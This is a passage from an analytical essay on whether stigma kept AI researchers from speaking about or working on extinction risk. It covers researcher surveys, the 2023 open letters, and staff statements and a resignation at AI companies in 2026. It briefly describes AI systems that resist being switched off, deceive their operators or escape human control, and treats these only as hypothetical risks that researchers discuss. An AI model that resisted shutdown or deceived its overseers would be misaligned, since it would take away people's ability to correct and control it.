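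The AI Impacts surveys can be used to test Granovetter's threshold model because they measured private opinion before and after people started to speak out. ChatGPT was released and the public statements of 2023 were made between the last two sets of results, yet the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. A general rise in private concern therefore can't explain the public alarm of 2023.

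This is consistent with a fall in stigma but doesn't establish one. A few hundred prominent scientists could have changed their minds without moving the median of a field with many thousands of members. Respondents also moved up the date by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers whose estimate of the danger hasn't changed have more reason to speak about it if they expect the technology thirteen years sooner.

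Senior and junior respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was about equally likely. So if professors and doctoral students behave differently in public, it is probably not because their beliefs differ.

### Important, but no more worth working on

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 researchers invited, 524 (17%) responded. Among respondents, 68% said AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, up from 47% in 2016.

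Part of that rise may come from a change in how safety research was defined. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included long-term existential risks. The 2019 survey defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, goals few engineers would oppose. However, AI Impacts kept the 2016 definition and got 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Its own figure for 2016 is 49%, slightly above Zhang and colleagues' figure. Support for safety research had therefore grown by 2022, though perhaps not by 2019.

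The reputational explanation holds only if the stigma around extinction has spread to the word "safety". But about half of researchers wanted more safety research in 2016, and most did by 2019. People who found the word embarrassing would be unlikely to answer this way, although it is easier to want society to fund safety research than to hire someone who does it.

AI Impacts also asked indirectly why so few people did the work. It summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system might follow people's instructions exactly and still not do what they wanted. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

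In the inequality V + M > q(n) × L, V is how much more a project is worth to a researcher than the best other thing she could do. If most researchers thought alignment was no more valuable than their own work, many would have had a V of zero or less and would not have switched, even if their colleagues had admired them for it. This is the best survey evidence that stigma wasn't the main obstacle for the typical researcher. It is weaker evidence about the minority who did think alignment was more valuable, and they are the people stigma could have kept out.

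In answer to another question in 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns, and many respondents may have been thinking of the public. Even so, a researcher who privately put the chance of extinction at 5% might have expected that, if she said so, colleagues would think she had misunderstood the research.

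### The quarrel over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that many respondents were carefully analysing the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

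The complaint is right about the question on long-run outcomes, which assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher who saw a 20% chance of it ever existing, and a 5% chance of extinction if it did, should put the overall risk from that route at 1%, yet she would have entered 5%. But the three direct questions don't include this assumption, and their medians were no lower.

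Grace replied in the same article that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She defends the survey more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before any mention of extinction, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result can't have come only from people who were already worried.

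Dietterich is one of the people who look at the survey questions and leave, and their absence could bias the result. According to AI Impacts, they make up about 15% of those who look. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If everyone who left had put the risk at zero, including them would raise that share to about 51% and lower the median to just under 5%. Their absence is therefore unlikely to have changed the result much.

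The survey's results are more vulnerable to bias from the much larger number of people who never opened it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were missing, and pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, including more attention to long-term risks and less to present problems.

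Some critics also think that people write "5%" when they mean something tiny. In another study, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace answers that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more. She is probably right that respondents meant a chance worth mentioning, but they may not have thought carefully about the number, and she agrees that experts' forecasts are unreliable.

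Organisations linked to effective altruism have paid for much of this work, which made some researchers distrust it. But Dietterich gave reasons that a neutral pollster could have acted on, and he said he liked some of the questions.

### Five per cent and three per cent

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided asking for probabilities. From 20 June to 22 July 2024, the team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts gives 4%, which counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team used (4.3% of those invited).

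In the survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk was less common, at 3.4%, than hype, at 5.1%.

This is compatible with a median extinction risk of 5%, because a person can have only one greatest worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of eventually destroying humanity and a 90% chance of filling the next election with fake videos may well write "misinformation". If all 3,718 people held her views and answered this way, their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but none of them would have named extinction as their greatest worry.

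AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2023, when it asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. In both surveys, researchers seem to rank misinformation above catastrophe when asked about concern rather than probability.

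The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Another 4.0% worried most about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Combined with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of respondents, because one answer could count under several headings. A 12% share would exceed that for malicious use, but a fair comparison would merge the other related categories too, and nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

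Still, it is strange to hold a 5% estimate calmly. Multiplied by the world's population, it gives 400 million expected deaths, far more than from fake videos. Most researchers evidently don't reason this way. They may keep the word "worry" for things they can see happening, or they might abandon the 5% estimate if they had to act on it.

Neither survey asked people to share their opinions in front of colleagues, so the difference between 5% and 3% can't measure a fear of speaking. The results do suggest that few people might have moved into alignment research out of concern about extinction. Adding the 4.0% who named alignment and control to the 3.4% gives at most 7.4%. In a department of 40 AI researchers, that is between one and three people, who would have had few like-minded colleagues even if nobody had ridiculed them.

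Opinion on the pace of AI may have changed more than opinion on extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. In the London survey of 2024, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). By November 2026, in the survey that Sandle reported, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

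These figures don't form a clear trend. Someone content with the current speed could oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" without wanting a slowdown, and slowing only the most advanced systems is a narrower demand than slowing all AI. If the shift is real, a professor who calls for a slowdown now agrees with many of her colleagues, though she might still lose friends whose grants depend on the companies she wants to slow.

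### Whether researchers misjudge one another

Pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but think few others do, could keep a whole field silent. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) can test for it because the survey asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, for their own opinions and their guesses about other specialists' opinions.

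The survey ran in May and June 2022. The results cover 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia, and 41% were faculty or senior managers. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. If respondents were hiding a view they wrongly thought was rare, the share who agreed should be higher than the average guess.

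| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), its benefits and its risks should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | +16 |
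| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% | −30 |

Pluralistic ignorance would lead researchers to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared these concerns. Respondents underestimated agreement with the item on AGI only very slightly, and they overestimated agreement with the item on catastrophe. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the actual figures by about five points either way. Language researchers in 2022 apparently knew quite well how many of their colleagues took these ideas seriously. The method can detect a large misjudgement, since the same researchers were badly wrong about their colleagues' views on scaling.

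The survey could miss a small underestimate of support for the catastrophe item. Michael and colleagues warn that people who aren't sure tend to guess near the middle, which would raise the average guess for a minority view and hide an underestimate. But two unrelated statements had almost the same support as the catastrophe item. One had 36% support and an average guess of 47%, and the other had 37% support and an average guess of 38%. The average guess for the catastrophe item was a little lower than both, so any underestimate was slight.

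Respondents also chose from bands 20 points wide, and the analysis counted each choice as the middle of its band. The average would be 37% if 65% of people chose the band from 20% to 40% and the rest chose the next one up. If everyone in the lower band actually meant 22%, the true average guess would be about 32%, four points below actual agreement. An error that small would be very unlikely to keep researchers from speaking out.

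The catastrophe item is also vague. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organisers, comments showed that people had read it in many ways, including as an AI system failing in unfamiliar conditions and setting off a weapons launch. A reader of the summary pointed out that one person might take "plausible" to mean a chance of 1% or more, and another might take it to mean "not impossible". So not all of the 36% feared a machine takeover, and nobody asked them to guess how many of their colleagues did.

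A professor can know exactly what her colleagues believe and still have reason to keep quiet. If 36% of NLP researchers think catastrophe is plausible, about three in four randomly chosen committees of five will have a majority who don't. The survey didn't measure whether that majority would hold her view against her. It also came too late to show what researchers believed from 2013 to 2015, when Krueger met the most mockery. But it does make it unlikely that NLP researchers in 2022 kept quiet only because they didn't know how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

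### What researchers had not read

Scientists can also ignore a danger because they have never studied the case for it. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

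Most respondents knew little of the field's vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

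Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think a subject is silly don't read about it. The same pattern would appear if a reputation trap led researchers to dismiss the topic before they had met the arguments, or if busy researchers had heard a summary and reasonably found it unconvincing.

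In a small test of this, Field had each survey respondent read one of four short texts and compared their opinions before and after. If lack of exposure were the main problem, the texts that argued for the danger should have made readers noticeably more worried than a news article that didn't mention it, but opinions barely changed after any of the texts. Reading a few pages is much less exposure than taking a course, though, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

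Contempt and criticism are hard to separate in the written comments. One respondent used guilt by association against a forecast in the reading, saying it "smells strongly" of the thinking in the books of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist whom many scientists had long distrusted. The same respondent then raised a proper objection, that a computer with as many transistors as the brain has neurons needn't be as intelligent as a person.

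Field took the survey's main statements from interviews by Vael Gates, who presented the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers in March 2022 and asked for their reactions. Field used a language model to extract the objections from 42 transcripts and turned the most common into nine statements, including that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AI systems will be tools without goals, and that safety work often wastes time.

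None of the nine mentions careers, funding or reputation. This is weak evidence that such things didn't matter, because Field was collecting objections to the argument. A researcher who thought the argument might be right, but stayed away because their next grant was for computer vision, would not have been objecting to it. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical writing. They may have trusted insiders more or wanted something they could test.

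Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. His sample included safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the study, but the average academic also disagreed with the statement. A professor who took up technical safety work in 2024 or 2025 probably had few colleagues who thought she was doing harm.

### What academics told interviewers

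The most direct testimony about reputation comes from the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues. They invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who accepted included three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students. The interviews were mainly about whether AI might soon improve itself at an explosive rate, which is related to existential risk but distinct from it.

One doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discussed them freely in Silicon Valley. A scientist at a leading AI company said that their employer encouraged discussion of these scenarios, but that in academia "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding "or something". Some researchers therefore still felt the stigma in 2025, two years after hundreds of scientists had signed public statements about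 extinction.

However, these are only two people, and neither described losing anything. The remark about funding came from someone outside academia, and its last two words suggest that it was a general impression. Krueger, who had his own memories of mockery, co-wrote the study with two others. Ten participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, which may have brought in more people who talk about these ideas.

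A professor in the study attributed the difference to scepticism in academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and did not mention fear. Brysse and her colleagues had found a similar ideal of restraint among climate scientists.

Some participants thought companies that depend on investors had reason to exaggerate what AI would soon do. Others said strong believers tend to leave universities for AI companies. If so, academics are sceptical partly because believers have left, and interviews with today's professors would understate how many academics once took the danger seriously.

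### The question nobody asked

These studies measured what researchers believe, what they worry about and, in one case, what they think their colleagues believe. None measured how researchers would treat a colleague who worked on extinction risk. The typical researcher thought other work was at least as valuable and had other worries about AI, which looks like a strong explanation, apart from reputation, for not working on extinction risk. The studies provide little evidence about the few who wanted to do the work but held back, beyond the remarks of two interviewees.

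A survey could measure the stigma by asking professors whether they would support tenure for an invented candidate who has published well on detecting when AI systems deceive their operators. Each professor would see only one of three versions of her file. In the first, she does this work to make AI products more reliable. In the second, she does it to prevent human extinction. In the third, she has the same reason as in the first but also campaigns publicly for a slowdown.

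The papers would be the same in every version, so neither the quality of the work nor the candidate being new to the topic could explain a difference in support. If 80% supported the first candidate and 70% the second, about one professor in ten would be holding the talk of extinction against her. To have a good chance of detecting a gap that size, the survey would need up to 390 professors per version, or about 1,170 in all. At the response rate AI Impacts got in 2023, that would mean inviting about 7,800.

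The survey should then ask each professor to guess what share of her colleagues would support the candidate, much as the NLP survey asked researchers to guess their peers' opinions. If 70% would vote for the woman who mentioned extinction but professors guessed 50%, fear of the stigma would be deterring people more than it should, and publishing the result might help. If the guesses were correct, the situation would improve only if more professors became willing to vote for her.

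The answers would describe the profession as it is now, because a professor asked today how she would have voted in 2014 would have to set aside everything she has since seen AI do.

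## The public statements of 2023 and those that followed

Between March and May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed public warnings about existential risk from AI, a subject David Krueger had been laughed at over ten years earlier. They may have spoken up because stigma had weakened, or because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the preceding months had changed their minds about the danger.

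### A cautious letter and a demanding one

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell signed it. An engineer could have signed it without expecting anything terrible to happen. The alarming material was in an accompanying document on research priorities, which pointed out that a system choosing the best way to finish a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from finishing. Krueger told his research group at the time that the document conveyed too little urgency. He thought this was probably deliberate, to win wider support.

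Eight years later the institute was much bolder. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Yoshua Bengio was listed as the first signatory and Russell as the second. So many people wanted to sign that the institute temporarily stopped adding names.

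The more claims a letter makes, the more reasons a sympathetic reader may have not to sign it. Someone who feared extinction from AI might still have thought that the pause letter's six months was too short, that GPT-4 was the wrong place to draw the line, or that a pause was impossible to enforce. If a reader has a 90% chance of accepting each of ten claims, and her doubts about them are independent, she has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of accepting them all. Employees of AI companies who signed the pause letter were also publicly telling their employers to stop work. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, did not sign, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

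### One sentence

All four signed the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. It is a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date, probability or mechanism, and proposes no remedy. Signatories could therefore disagree about whether to support a pause and whether the danger was five or fifty years away.

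Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, says that he initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. He describes it as the end of a decade of arguing with other AI researchers. Its introduction gives two purposes: to make these concerns easier to voice, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows everyone else knows it. A professor may have worked out from conversations that a third of her colleagues are worried, but when someone calls her a crank, she can't point to those conversations the way she can point to a list of names.

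The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights signatories whom a computer scientist would find hard to dismiss, including the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. Because the names were published together, nobody had to be the only public signatory while waiting for others to sign.

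The invented formula used earlier for the chance that colleagues hold a topic against someone, q(n) = 1/(n + 2), shows how much the number of earlier signatories could matter. If the possible loss is 10 units, the expected loss is 5 for a person who signs alone and about 0.03 for someone who signs after 350 others. Real colleagues don't follow the formula this neatly, but a long first list clearly makes it harder to single anyone out.

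The statement's brevity made it easy to sign but makes the signatures hard to interpret, because people who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1% to 50% could sign it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave it a chance of at least 10%. If the same share of the roughly 20,000 authors the survey team contacted held that view, more than 9,000 of them could have signed without changing their minds, but only a few hundred AI scientists did. Some of the others may have been afraid to, but most had probably never received an invitation, and many scientists don't sign open letters about anything.

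Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he respected many of the industry's signatories and thought most were sincere, but that it took "far less sacrifice" to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the bias and job losses that AI was already causing. He expected the warnings to lead to workshops, vague white papers and donations to computer science laboratories that adopted the right language. If he was right about the donations, some academics in 2023 had something to gain by talking about extinction.

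### The professors who signed

The Center for AI Safety labels some signatories as AI scientists. At least 160 of them were listed as professors as of October 2024.

| Rank | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full professor | 84 | 53% |
| Associate professor | 23 | 14% |
| Assistant professor | 37 | 23% |
| Emeritus or retired | 16 | 10% |

Most of the other AI scientists on the list worked for companies, especially Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

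If fear for their reputations had kept professors silent, retired professors should have been unusually willing to sign. They make up a tenth of these professors, but we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many retired AI professors there are. The 37 assistant professors are more informative. Many of them would soon need senior colleagues to support them for tenure, yet in May 2023 they publicly signed a statement about human extinction alongside Hinton and Bengio. Any fears they had weren't enough to stop them, but the list doesn't show how many other assistant professors considered signing and decided against it.

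At least ten of the 160 gave their university as the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor, and five of those ten were assistant professors. This is what we would expect if people take their cue from colleagues at their own university rather than from the wider field. But Toronto also has one of the largest AI groups in the world, and people who work together forward each other's emails. Some of the ten may simply have found Hinton's arguments convincing.

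Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He ran AI research at Meta, and none of the company's leaders had signed when the center issued its press release. LeCun had argued publicly for years that the fears were misplaced, so it is easy to explain why he didn't sign without appealing to stigma.

### Why Hinton and Bengio had not spoken earlier

Hinton announced at the beginning of May 2023, aged 75, that he had left Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that Hinton left specifically so that he could speak freely about the risk. Hinton told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He had therefore held back as an employee, but he did not say that he had been afraid of what other scientists would think.

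Hinton also gave a more basic reason. He had believed that general AI was decades away, and he had recently revised that estimate. A conversation that The New Yorker reported in 2015 supports his account. He told Nick Bostrom that he did not expect such AI before 2070, and that he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued with the research, he replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He said this in front of a journalist, which suggests that he was not guarding his reputation. He seems to have been pessimistic about AI for years without thinking the matter urgent.

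Bengio had dismissed the danger more firmly. Krueger remembers him arguing, around the time *Superintelligence* came out, that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. After ChatGPT appeared, he concluded that human-level AI might be a few years to a couple of decades away, rather than the decades or centuries he had previously expected. He signed the pause letter within four months of ChatGPT's release.

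He has also tried to explain why he didn't take the arguments seriously sooner. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2023 that it is very hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's work might endanger humanity. This psychological obstacle differs from stigma because it would affect even a researcher whose colleagues were all tolerant. The explanation is also unflattering to him, which makes it more believable than one that blamed other people.

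Neither Hinton nor Bengio named his reputation among scientists as a reason for his silence, and both revised their estimates when the technology improved. This is what one would expect if they had been silent because they sincerely didn't believe in the risk, rather than to protect their reputations. However, people often don't know why they failed to consider something, and it is easy to leave an idea unexamined when good colleagues find it ridiculous. The two cases are also weak evidence about ordinary professors, because by 2023 both men were so eminent that scorn could do them little harm, and before that they had been among the people whose opinions determined what was respectable.

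### From professors to company staff

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement with a much stronger demand. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This mix of signatories was an effective way to show politicians that the worry crossed party lines, but it was probably less useful to an assistant professor trying to convince her department that the worry was scientific.

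By July 2026 the most prominent warning, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from people who worked for AI companies. It describes a risk that AI will improve faster than people can "understand or control the resulting systems", and notes that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not mention extinction. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase three years before.

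At least nine of the first twenty people named on the 2026 statement had also signed the extinction statement. Two of them, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, signed in 2023 as professors at Berkeley. In 2026 Song signed as a vice president at Meta and Dragan as a vice president at Google, which shows that part of the initiative had moved from universities to companies. Meta's position had also changed, although by then different people were running its research.

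The 2026 statement was for company employees, so the absence of professors from the list doesn't mean that they had lost interest. But employees had some advantages as messengers, because they had seen models that the public had not and it was their own work that would slow down. Professors could no longer claim to know more about the most advanced systems than anyone in industry.

The 1,171 signatures are weak evidence of courage. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed. The request also placed little burden on the companies, which could keep working at full speed while the government looked for a way to pace everyone. At companies like this, the professional risk of discussing loss of control may have almost vanished, or even reversed, so that employees who thought the idea silly kept quiet instead.

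### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, took a greater risk. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on it, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

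His sacrifice was financial. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and his shares would have vested after six, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's written claim that senior people soften their language for the press matters more here than his resignation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I hear the same people express fear privately." Several colleagues then spoke openly. Evan Hubinger, who put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising very capable systems, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Lichtenberg reported that a third Anthropic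 researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Five days later Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) reports this in *I Agree With Jacob* and calls the episode a preference cascade, a term borrowed from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people reveal a view they had been hiding because they see others reveal it.

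Coxon's description exaggerates how much had been hidden. Hubinger and Amodei had both signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Amodei had already publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned a day before Coxon's post that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. The bluntness of Anthropic's staff was new, as was Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan. Coxon may still be right about other executives, but nobody has compared what particular people said in private with what they said in public.

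If executives do soften their words, they may be worried about investors and regulators rather than their scientific reputation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and a chief executive who talks about killing everyone may cause alarm. Professors don't face this commercial pressure. Marks's observation may not apply to universities either, since senior and junior researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave similar estimates of the danger. Anthropic's founders set the company up with safety in mind, so its senior staff are likely to be concerned about the danger.

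Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, disputes the usual version of the story in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon feared such AI long before he joined either company and belonged to an organised movement that helped him publicise his exit. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. If he is right about the rest, Coxon isn't an example of a researcher whose work inside the companies changed his mind. The publicity was at least partly planned, since paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the first post. But planning doesn't explain away the replies, which came from people who still worked at Anthropic and signed their names.

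Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. According to Lichtenberg, Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because much of the American public had turned against building data centres during 2026. Social media views measure public attention and are weak evidence of professional respect. Still, the three insiders gave similar warnings, so the audience's mood apparently mattered more than who was speaking, and the same could be true of the 2023 statements.

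### Whether the statements changed the norm

People who worked on the extinction statement hoped that it would make the subject respectable. To find out whether it did, we would need to compare how professors treated colleagues who talked about extinction shortly before the statement and shortly after it. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the surveys of researchers' beliefs were too far apart in time to separate the effect of the statements from that of the new models.

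| Date | New model | Public statement | Survey of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2022 | | | NLP survey and AI Impacts |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | | |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | | |
| 22 March 2023 | | Call for a six-month pause | |
| 1 May 2023 | | Hinton's departure from Google | |
| 30 May 2023 | | Extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | | | AI Impacts |

Any change in survey answers between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 could have come from either the new models or the public statements. More frequent surveys would have helped only a little to separate the two effects, because the pause letter came eight days after GPT-4.

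A comparison group could help separate the effect of the statements from that of the models and everything else that happened that year. Suppose that in 2022, 40% of professors would have supported tenure for a candidate who wrote about extinction, and that by late 2023 support had risen to 52% among ChatGPT users who had never heard of the statements and 57% among those who had. The statements would then account for the extra five points in the second group, and the models and other events for the 12-point rise in the first. But professors who had heard of the statements were probably more interested in the subject to begin with, so their support might have risen faster anyway.

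Researchers could avoid that problem by showing the names of the eminent signatories to a random half of a group of professors, then asking the whole group about the candidate. Everyone would have seen the same AI systems, so any difference between the halves' answers would come from the names. The experiment would miss much of the effect if most of the professors already knew who had signed.

Even a perfect comparison couldn't show that the statements alone changed the norm, because the models helped to cause the statements. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds, and their names then made it easier for others to sign. The norm might not have changed without the models, or without two famous scientists willing to speak.

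The heads of three leading AI companies refused to sign the pause letter but signed the extinction statement ten weeks later. Better models can't easily explain the change, because no AI system released in between was as startling as GPT-4. Signing the statement committed them to much less, and its organisers approached people differently. This rough comparison therefore supports the idea that what people risk by signing affects who signs, though for the company heads the risk was mostly commercial.

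The mockery that Krueger met had mostly ended by about 2016, so the statements of 2023 can't have ended the worst of the scorn, at least where Krueger worked. Attitudes could also improve without anything like ChatGPT. The respected names on the 2015 letter may have helped, although deep learning was improving quickly in those years too.

The public statements didn't end all of the reputational cost. *Nature* published an editorial against talk of AI doomsday the month after the extinction statement, and a doctoral student interviewed in 2025 still expected academics to deride such ideas.

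The famous signatories look unlikely to have set off an information cascade among AI researchers in 2023. In such a cascade, as Lichtenberg describes it, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy a belief because so many others seem to hold it. Anonymous estimates of the danger should then have risen, but the median in the AI Impacts surveys stayed where it was. Any effect on ordinary researchers was therefore probably on their willingness to speak, though they might also have spoken more often just because journalists had started to ask them.

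### What a signature costs

A professor who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 could go back to computer vision the next day, with her grants, students and half-written papers unaffected. If she had switched to alignment instead, she would have faced all the difficulties of being new to a topic. In the inequality V + M > q(n) × L, the statements could lower the right-hand side, but they did little to raise V, the value of the work to her, because they didn't give her anything useful to do about extinction.

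Hundreds of people could therefore sign while senior scientists hardly changed what they worked on. Bengio turned his research towards safety, but Hinton, whose name was at the top of the list, did not start a laboratory to work on the problem. When he left Google, he told an interviewer that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of details.

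## Whether senior academics moved into the field

Researchers publish far more on AI safety than they did before 2023, but that alone doesn't show that established professors took up the subject. The additional papers could have come from new students, newly hired professors, company staff, or people who renamed the research they were already doing. Nobody seems to have counted the professors who moved into the field, so the evidence has to come from counts of papers and specialists, lists of sympathetic academics, and a few well-documented cases.

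### Two counts of papers

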